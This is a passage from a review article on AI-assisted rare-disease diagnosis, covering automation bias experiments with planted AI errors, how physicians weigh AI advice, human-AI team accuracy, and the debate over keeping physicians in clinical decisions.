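Language models may do better than such rules, but their flags are also less likely to be correct when fewer patients have a rare disease. *RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from RaDaR's, describes a model that estimates whether a patient has any rare disease from the information available at a first visit. It flagged 77.8% of patients with a rare disease and 6.5% of those without one. About a quarter of the patients in the test had a rare disease, and most of the flags were correct. If only one patient in 100 had a rare disease, about one flag in nine would be correct, a drop similar to that of DeepRare's screening program.

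Physicians who follow up such flags may find nobody with the disease. Hersh, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease*, used a program to search 205,571 records at an Oregon medical centre for undiagnosed acute hepatic porphyria, which can cause attacks of severe abdominal pain. After reviewing the highest-ranked records by hand, they identified 22 patients with typical symptoms and no other explanation. Seven took a urine test costing about $70, and none had the disease. Other rare diseases may instead require a biopsy or an expensive genetic test.

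A larger trial at Peking Union and other sites could provide some of the missing evidence. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence for Rare Disease Diagnosis* describes a plan to recruit 150 physicians to diagnose a mix of rare and non-rare cases, some with an AI developed at the hospital and some without. The entry does not name the AI, so it may not be RaDaR. With non-rare cases included, the researchers could count how often the AI leads physicians to diagnose a rare disease by mistake.

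## Experiments with wrong AI advice: automation bias and anchoring

The RaDaR trial did not show how many of the physicians' confident wrong answers came from the AI. To test whether physicians believe an AI when it is wrong, researchers need many cases in which it is wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. Most of these experiments concern common conditions such as breast cancer, pneumonia and heart failure. None of those described here planted errors in rare-disease cases, so applying their results to rare diseases is an inference.

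### Why researchers plant errors

The effects of wrong advice are hard to study when an AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Some of those 120 readings are probably uninformative too. An AI can turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the physician would have been right without it, and physicians often get the same cases wrong as the AI, as in the orthopaedic study.

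Researchers can deliberately attach wrong advice to cases that physicians usually solve, and show other physicians the right advice for the same cases. But these planted errors are usually much more frequent than the AI's real errors, and may be easier or harder to spot.

The two forms of automation bias are omission errors, in which a person misses what the machine did not flag, and commission errors, in which a person gives up a correct judgement for the machine's wrong one. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) traces these terms to Mosier and colleagues.

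To count either kind, researchers need to know what physicians would have answered without the advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents reading breast images, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That count could include mistakes the residents would have made on their own.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

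The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in *Radiology* in May 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

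| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that could send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

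*Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but cautions that the AI was simulated and wrong unusually often. The radiologists also had advice on every mammogram, so the drop from 80% to 20% combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% alone, for example, wrong advice lowered their score by 40 points, not 60. Still, it is hard to believe that they would have scored only 20% without advice.

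In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI's findings, some of which were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated the false-alarm scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group apparently had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experience fully protects against automation bias.

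The errors above were commission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes omission errors in a study of radiologists, whose median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at those cases. They may therefore have missed some of the cancers because they searched less carefully, not because they saw the cancer and deferred to the AI.

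### Biased models and explanations that did not help

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI. The study randomized 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause of each patient's acute respiratory failure. They saw two cases without AI, then six with it. A reasonably accurate model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three.

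Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Unlike the mammography experiment, this study compares wrong advice with no advice, so the 11.3-point drop directly estimates the harm done by wrong advice.

Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which marks the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, although pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. In one case the University of Michigan published, the heatmap highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

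The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not reduce the harm, but the interval is also consistent with heatmaps reducing it by more than half.

One reason for the weak effect is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model inferred from them. A clinician has to realise both that highlighted bones mean the model is responding to age and that age is a poor basis for diagnosing pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

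### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Language models give their advice in fluent text, which could be more persuasive than a score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

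Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the physicians received ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Consulting the AI was optional, and all physicians could also use conventional references.

Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

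These averages cover all six cases, only three of which were altered, so they understate the effect of each error. If the group with flawed advice also scored 90.5% on the unaltered cases, it would have had to score about 62% on the altered ones to average 76.1% overall.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors caused automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI advice. Physicians who accepted all the right advice and ignored all the wrong advice would still have scored lower in the flawed-advice group, because they would have had useful help on only three cases instead of six. In the trial, trained physicians didn't reliably recover from bad advice, even though they could consult references. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

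### When radiologists give an AI too little weight

Physicians can also make the opposite error and underrate an AI's advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray. The researchers scored all the estimates against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

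CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. Their estimates did move toward the AI's, which made the radiologists more accurate when its predictions were very confident and less accurate when they were uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. It is simplest with odds: a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose that an AI flag is nine times as likely when a patient has a condition as when the patient doesn't. If the flag is independent of what the radiologist already knows, it multiplies the odds by nine. In logarithms, multiplying becomes adding, and the researchers give each part a weight:

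$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{AI's multiplier}) + d \cdot \log(\text{radiologist's own odds})$$

A perfect reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and uses a multiplier that reflects only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own information. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists instead gave the AI less weight than their own information ($b < d$) and treated the two as independent, even though both depended on the same X-ray.

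Two invented patients show how these errors work. Suppose the radiologist gives the AI half weight ($b = 0.5$ and $d = 1$), so a multiplier of nine becomes its square root, three.

The first patient's history suggests a 20% chance of the condition, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI, which hasn't seen the history, flags the X-ray. The flag should multiply the odds by 9, raising them to 9 to 4, or 69%. A radiologist who gives the flag half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only 3, which raises them to 3 to 4, or 43%. If the radiologist reports the condition only when its probability is above 50%, they miss it.

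The second patient starts with a 5% chance of having the condition, or odds of 1 to 19. The radiologist notices a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it, which makes the odds 9 to 19, or 32%. The AI then flags the X-ray because of the same shadow. The flag adds no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 32%. But the radiologist treats it as new evidence and multiplies the odds by three, giving 27 to 19, or 59%.

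| | Before the AI's flag | Correct estimate after it | Radiologist's estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1: AI adds new evidence | 20% | 69% | 43% |
| Patient 2: AI repeats the same evidence | 32% | 32% | 59% |

The same radiologist moves too little for the first patient and too far for the second. Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting alone cannot make AI assistance harmful, because a small move in the right direction is still an improvement, but that treating overlapping evidence as independent can make it harmful. Later theoretical work, including *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), also finds conditions in which showing people an informative AI signal makes their decisions worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models how the AI's capability and the overlap between its evidence and the person's own affect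 whether assistance helps or harms.

The formula may not describe how people think. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested it on 377 US residents who judged from photographs whether people were over 21. After each judgement, an AI told them which answer was more likely. On average, they moved seven percentage points toward its answer. People who had been nearly certain of the opposite answer moved the most, whereas the formula predicts small moves for them. Two other models fitted the data better. The participants were not physicians, and the AI gave no probabilities, so radiologists may behave differently. Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the AI brought no average gain does not depend on the formula.

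### Radiologists and childhood intussusception

Another study found a large gap between what an AI detected and what radiologists reported with its help. In intussusception, one part of a young child's bowel slides into the next, which can block the bowel and cut off its blood supply. Ultrasound detects it reliably, but many hospitals take an X-ray first. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists read X-rays of 158 children, 49 of whom had the condition. Six months later, they read the same X-rays again with the AI's scores and heatmaps.

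Sensitivity is the share of affected children whom a reader identified, and specificity is the share of unaffected children whom the reader correctly cleared.

| | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity alone | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year resident | 59.2% | 51.0% | 55.0% | 92.7% |
| Second-year resident | 42.9% | 40.8% | 87.2% | 92.7% |
| Paediatric radiologist | 46.9% | 51.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% |
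| All three | 49.7% | 47.6% | 77.1% | 93.0% |
| AI alone | 81.7% | | 81.7% | |

The AI flagged about 40 of the 49 children with intussusception. With its help, the three radiologists identified 25, 20 and 25. So in at least 50 readings, a radiologist missed a case the AI had correctly flagged.

The radiologists also became more reluctant to report intussusception. They reported it 148 times when working alone and 93 times with the AI (calculated from the percentages). If they had always followed the AI, they would have reported it about 180 times. Most of the drop came from the first-year resident, who raised dozens fewer false alarms with the AI. The radiologists seem to have accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones.

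The way the AI presented its results may explain part of the gap. The researchers counted any score above about 0.30 as positive when they evaluated the AI alone. A radiologist who saw a score of 0.40 for intussusception and didn't know this cut-off could reasonably have read it as "probably not". If that happened often, telling radiologists the cut-off might reduce the gap.

Lee and colleagues emphasise the improvement in specificity and in AUC, a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity. They report that overall AUC rose by 15.2 points, but the individual radiologists gained 14.7, 1.7 and 4.3 points, so the overall figure probably depends on how the researchers pooled the readings. Accepting more missed cases in exchange for fewer false alarms is also questionable in screening, because a missed case can end in a perforated bowel, while a false alarm leads to an ultrasound.

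### Telling the errors apart

Low accuracy with AI can come from several errors, and a final score doesn't distinguish them. The changes in physicians' answers are more informative:

| Error | Before the AI's advice | AI's advice | After the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias (commission) | Right answer | Wrong | The AI's wrong answer |
| Anchoring on one's own diagnosis | Wrong answer | Right | The same wrong answer |
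| Anchoring on the AI's diagnosis | Several possible diseases | One disease or a short list | Fewer diseases that the AI left out |

A physician who keeps a wrong answer after seeing the AI's correct one may be anchored on the first answer, or may have considered the AI's suggestion properly but lacked the knowledge to recognise it as right. When physicians see the AI's answer first, as in the mammography experiment, they have no earlier answer to compare, so such a design can't distinguish automation bias from anchoring on the AI. The intussusception study recorded answers with and without AI but reports only totals. Its nearly unchanged sensitivity could mean that radiologists kept their original answers, or that they corrected some and changed others from right to wrong.

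The skin-disease study by Chanda and colleagues allows a comparison of under-reliance and automation bias, although the AI's mistakes occurred naturally and were therefore few. In 171 of 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. Physicians failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of these, which is under-reliance. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of these, which is automation bias.

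Physicians failed to adopt about 36% of the right advice they needed and followed about 35% of the wrong advice that could hurt their accuracy. Although these rates were almost equal, under-reliance reduced accuracy more because the AI was usually right.

Chanda and colleagues report that physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Automation bias accounts for 17 of these changes. In the other six, the AI's answer was also right, so the physician must have changed the answer for some other reason, perhaps a slip.

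Anchoring on the AI's diagnosis is harder to detect, because a study has to collect a full list of possible diseases before and after the advice. Most of these experiments recorded only one answer, or a rating for a few fixed conditions.

### Why rare diseases may make both errors worse

A physician who doesn't know a disease has little basis for judging whether it fits the patient, so the decision to accept the AI's suggestion depends mostly on how much the physician trusts the AI in general. This makes it easier to accept wrong suggestions and to reject right ones, and may explain why physicians rejected some of the advice in the orthopaedic study.

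This is an inference, but some of the evidence fits it. Inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more than experienced ones did, and the less senior orthopaedic specialists adopted less of the correct advice on rare diseases. These were different physicians doing different tasks, so the findings don't show that the same lack of knowledge causes both errors in one person.

Physicians could also reject correct suggestions because the disease is rare. A physician is normally right to doubt a diagnosis that applies to one person in 100,000. But the patient's unusual findings may already have ruled out most of the common explanations, and a physician who still relies on the 1-in-100,000 figure will doubt the suggestion too much. This habit lowers accuracy in a study where every patient has a rare disease, but it prevents many false diagnoses in a clinic, where most patients don't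 have one.

Looking up an unfamiliar disease should help, but the check may not be independent of the AI's suggestion. DeepRare, for example, searches Orphanet and the medical literature. A physician who checks its suggestion on Orphanet may find the same description that led DeepRare to the disease and count it as a second piece of evidence. That would repeat the radiologist's mistake with the second patient above.

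Many rare diseases have a genetic or biochemical test that can show a diagnosis is wrong before treatment starts. For these diseases, automation bias would lead to unnecessary tests and delay more often than to wrong treatment.

The high error rates in planted-error experiments are also less unrealistic for rare diseases. The mammography suggestions were wrong for 30% of the 40 test images, and ChatGPT-4o's altered advice was wrong in half of the cases. Without any planted errors, RareSeek-R1's first answer was wrong in 42% of the cases it shared with physicians. Researchers could therefore measure automation bias in rare-disease diagnosis without planting errors, as long as they recorded which of the physicians' right answers became wrong after they saw the AI's advice.

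### Remedies that researchers have tested

Dratsch suggested in an interview with the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable could reduce automation bias. The mammography experiment tested none of these, and evidence from other studies on the first two is discouraging. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's probabilities, told them how accurate it was and gave them 50 practice examples, but the radiologists still used it poorly. In the experiment with photographs, Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants how accurate the AI was, and both halves showed the same pattern of updating.

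Physicians' trust in wrong advice may have little to do with whether it comes from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an experiment that gave clinicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and found no difference in their accuracy.

Visual explanations have had small effects at best. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a visual explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The study did not test whether explanations help physicians notice when the AI is wrong.

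Cited sources have a stronger but mixed association with physicians' decisions. When physicians in the skin-disease study had the right answer and the AI gave wrong advice, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they judged that none of the AI's citations supported the advice, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. A supportive citation was still a useful clue overall, because the AI was right on 93% of questions with one and 66% of those without.

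Another remedy is for the AI to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treated patients with the same three causes of respiratory failure as in the 2023 study. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the AI replaced its wrong predictions with a message that it deferred to the clinician. The results below are for the conditions on which the AI had a prediction worth withholding:

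| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction didn't mean the condition was absent, but they seem to have partly interpreted it that way. The researchers also suggest that the conditions with a displayed prediction came to mind more easily. Either explanation would be a form of anchoring on the AI, in which clinicians consider fewer possibilities than they would have alone. A rare-disease AI that lists five diseases omits thousands of others, so it might have a similar effect, but the researchers didn't test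 that.

The trial was also a best case, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, whereas an AI in clinical use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. When the AI withheld predictions, clinicians who had used such tools before regained all the accuracy they had lost, while clinicians new to them regained only a quarter. This suggests that practice might help, but the experienced users were also more likely to be physicians, and the comparison was exploratory.

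Whether the physician or the AI answered first made only a small difference overall in the second GPT-4 trial. A newer trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a combination of information about the AI's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. In March 2026 it was recruiting 50 participants to use ChatGPT-5.1.

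In a press release from RSNA (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the chest X-ray study, and the physician Eric Topol argue for avoiding the problem by clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues' calculations support this for chest X-rays. Most cases were best left to either the AI or the radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who had seen the AI's prediction. They also calculate that assistance would be the best choice for many more patients if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information. Dividing rare-disease cases this way would require an AI whose confidence reliably indicates when it is right, including for diseases with very few recorded patients.

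## When adding a physician lowers accuracy: the studies compared

The table below collects the main scores from the studies described so far. A blank means the researchers reported no score for that condition.

| Study | What the score measures | Unaided physicians | AI alone | Assisted physicians | Merged by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, PhenoBrain | Top-1 recall | 44.7% | 49.3% | | 67.7% |
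| Zhao and colleagues, DeepRare | Top-1 recall | 54.6% | 64.4% | | |
| Nori and colleagues, MAI-DxO | Correct final diagnosis | 36% | 83% | | |
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | Points on a grid (median) | 74% | 92% | 76% | |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 | Points on a grid (mean) | 75% | 87% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | |
| Li and colleagues, Claude, intermediate | Correct single diagnosis | 42.2% | 90% | 68.8% | |
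| Li and colleagues, Claude, senior | Correct single diagnosis | 58.7% | 90% | 83.3% | |
| Yang and colleagues, RareSeek-R1, junior | Top-1 recall | 37.6% | 58.2% | 54.5% | |
| Yang and colleagues, RareSeek-R1, middle | Top-1 recall | 47.9% | 58.2% | 59.7% | |
| Yang and colleagues, RareSeek-R1, senior | Top-1 recall | 57.6% | 58.2% | 67.0% | |
| Chen and colleagues, RaDaR | Correct final diagnosis | 28.0% | | 49.4% | |

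Scores are comparable only within a row, because the cases, physicians and scoring rules differ between rows. In the two GPT-4 trials, for example, most of the points were for explanations, and the cases were not mostly rare diseases. Physicians working without AI could look things up in every study except those of Claude and RareSeek-R1.

Assisted physicians scored lower than AI alone in five of the seven rows that have scores for both. The exceptions are the middle-ranking and senior physicians who used RareSeek-R1, the least accurate AI in the seven rows.

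### How many of the AI's answers a physician can afford to change

Suppose an AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and a physician sees each answer before making the final decision. Let $k$ be the share of the AI's right answers that the physician keeps right, and $r$ the share of its errors that the physician repairs. Then

$$\text{team accuracy} = a \cdot k + (1-a) \cdot r$$

The team beats the AI if this is greater than $a$, which means that

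$$(1-a) \cdot r > a \cdot (1-k)$$

The left side is the share of cases that the physician repairs, and the right side is the share that the physician spoils. Solving for $k$ gives the share of right answers that the physician has to keep:

$$k > 1 - \frac{(1-a) \cdot r}{a}$$

| AI's accuracy | Physician repairs 25% of errors | Repairs 50% | Repairs 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | must keep over 83% | over 67% | over 33% |
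| 75% | over 92% | over 83% | over 67% |
| 90% | over 97% | over 94% | over 89% |

Suppose the AI is right in 60 of 100 cases. A physician who corrects half of its 40 errors gains 20 cases, so the two together are more accurate than the AI alone if the physician changes fewer than 20 of the 60 right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right in 90 cases, correcting half of its errors gains only five, so the physician has to change fewer than five of the 90 right answers to wrong ones.

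A physician who behaves the same way with two AIs can therefore improve on the accuracy of one and lower that of the other. For example, a physician might keep 80% of an AI's correct answers and fix half of its errors. With an AI as accurate as RareSeek-R1 (58%), the team scores 67%, nine points above the AI alone. With one as accurate as Claude in the orthopaedic study (90%), the team scores 77%, thirteen points below the AI alone. The second team is still better for patients, and its physician looks worse only because the AI used for comparison is more accurate.

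Based on the counts given earlier, the 42 orthopaedic physicians, who averaged 74% with Claude's help, together kept between 76% and 82% of its right first choices and repaired between 6% and 52% of its wrong ones. If they kept 82%, they repaired only 6%, and if they kept 76%, they repaired 52%. Even if they had repaired every error, they would have needed to keep more than 89% of Claude's right choices to beat it. Yang and colleagues published only totals, so the same calculation for their seniors also gives a range. The seniors could have kept all of RareSeek-R1's right answers and repaired 21% of its errors, or kept 80% and repaired 49%.

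The formula treats $k$ and $r$ as fixed, but both could change as AI improves. The remaining errors may be harder to repair, because the same patients are often difficult for both AI and physicians. Yu and colleagues compared language models' answers for 158 patients with rare blood diseases with the diagnoses physicians had recorded at admission. The models tended to do better on the cases where the physicians had also done better, with a rank correlation of 0.57 for top-10 accuracy. But physicians who know that an AI is very accurate may overrule it less often, which would raise $k$. As the AI improves, the physician needs better reasons to overrule it, but the team can still match or beat the AI alone.

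### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

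| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This loss came from experiments in which the AI alone outperformed people. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually outperformed both.

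The gain is the more surprising half of that split, because a team whose score was simply the average of its members' scores could never beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. The people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones.

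The rare-disease studies roughly fit this explanation. The senior physicians who used RareSeek-R1 started less than one point behind it and finished nine points ahead. The intermediate orthopaedic physicians started 48 points behind Claude and finished 21 behind. But these are only two studies, and the first GPT-4 trial fits less well, since its physicians started 18 points behind and finished almost as far behind.

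In the meta-analysis, neither showing the AI's confidence nor adding an explanation significantly affected whether teams outperformed both the human and the AI working alone, which is relevant to how hospitals set up such tools. The type of task did make a significant difference. Teams did worse than the better of the two when they chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and better, though not significantly, when they created something such as a text or an image (+0.19). Rare-disease diagnosis doesn't fit neatly into either group, because a physician has to think of the options before choosing among thousands of them.

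The averages may not apply directly to a clinic, because the participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors, and results varied enormously between experiments. The literature search also ended in June 2023, before either GPT-4 trial. Comparing a team with the better of two measured scores is slightly biased against the team, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. This bias is unlikely to explain an effect as large as −0.54, but it could account for part of the overall −0.23.

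Later reviews restricted to medicine have fewer studies to draw on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Only two could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy. In those two, physicians with a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is almost useless. Across two studies that used composite scores, physicians with a model scored 4.9 percentage points higher (confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). In the studies that also tested AI alone, physicians working with AI did not always outperform it.

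*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) mentions a larger review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physician-AI teams did not outperform medical AI alone. The medical evidence agrees with the broader meta-analysis, but there is too little of it to show how much accuracy is usually lost by adding a physician.

### The argument for taking physicians out of some decisions

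The Medical Economics headline refers to *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an article by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published in *JAMA* in August 2026. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser. The four argue that autonomous AI will probably surpass physicians who use AI, at least in medical work that consists mainly of thinking.

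Their first premise is that AI already equals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. In 159 simulated consultations, for example, physicians who judged the conversations rated Google's AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, and human doctors in 50%. In a 2023 trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

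The second premise, drawn from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and the first GPT-4 trial, is that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, a person who checks its work tends to make the result worse. Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. According to epocrates, it appears in 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, in which physicians who rely on AI may lose the ability to catch its mistakes. Endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies have shown some loss of skill. In the formula above, aversion lowers $k$ and deskilling lowers $r$.

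Emanuel and colleagues also offer chess as a precedent. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and for years afterwards a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. By 2017, the computer alone was better than the best such teams. They expect AI to be ready to work without a physician in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and want regulators, insurers and medical schools to start preparing.

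The article concedes that most of the evidence comes from simulations, that some recent studies still found physicians equal to AI or better, and that surgery and other physical procedures need people. It also makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. The two writers with commercial interests are Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla, who has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

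Some of their comparisons overstate AI's lead, which is large even when physicians can look things up. One compares OpenAI's o3, which ranked the right disease first in 60% of 377 hard cases, with 20 physicians who did so in 15.9% of 302. Those physicians appear to be the ones in McDuff and colleagues' AMIE study, and 15.9% was their score before they looked anything up. With search engines and reference works, they reached 24.3%. Similarly, MAI-DxO was about four times as accurate as physicians without references, but 2.3 times as accurate as those with them.

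They also treat older studies inconsistently. According to epocrates, they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the experiments behind their second premise are just as old. This is partly defensible, because that premise concerns how people treat advice, and people haven't changed as fast as the models. The formula suggests that newer models would make the problem worse if physicians kept behaving the same way. But they might not, since in the second GPT-4 trial a different procedure brought physicians within two to five points of the AI.

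Chess is also an imperfect comparison because a chess program always has the complete position, while a diagnostic AI has only what someone has recorded. In rare diseases, an unrecorded finding is often the one that matters for the diagnosis.

### The case for keeping physicians in the decision

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to emphasise that AI should assist physicians. The American College of Physicians (ACP) holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

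Vinay Prasad, a physician and commentator, says his colleagues responded fiercely to the *JAMA* article, but he considers its central claim entirely possible.

The strongest practical argument for physicians is that someone has to gather the findings. *Beyond autonomy*, which argues for AI as a teammate, points out that AMIE outperformed primary care physicians in text-only conversations with unlimited time and no real patients. RareSeek-R1 used records built from the questions physicians had asked and the tests they had ordered, and it did worse when parts of those records were missing. Its top-1 recall was 68.4% with complete records. It fell to 52.3% when Yang and colleagues removed the results of tests such as scans and blood work, and to 46.3% without the patient's main complaint.

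This supports keeping physicians at the bedside, but not necessarily letting them make the final diagnosis. A physician could collect the findings and leave the ranking of diseases to the AI. Accuracy studies can test both parts of the claim if participants have to obtain the findings themselves. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized study closer to that situation. Physicians with AI did not differ significantly from the AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24 in the physicians' favour, but the interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so either could have been much better.

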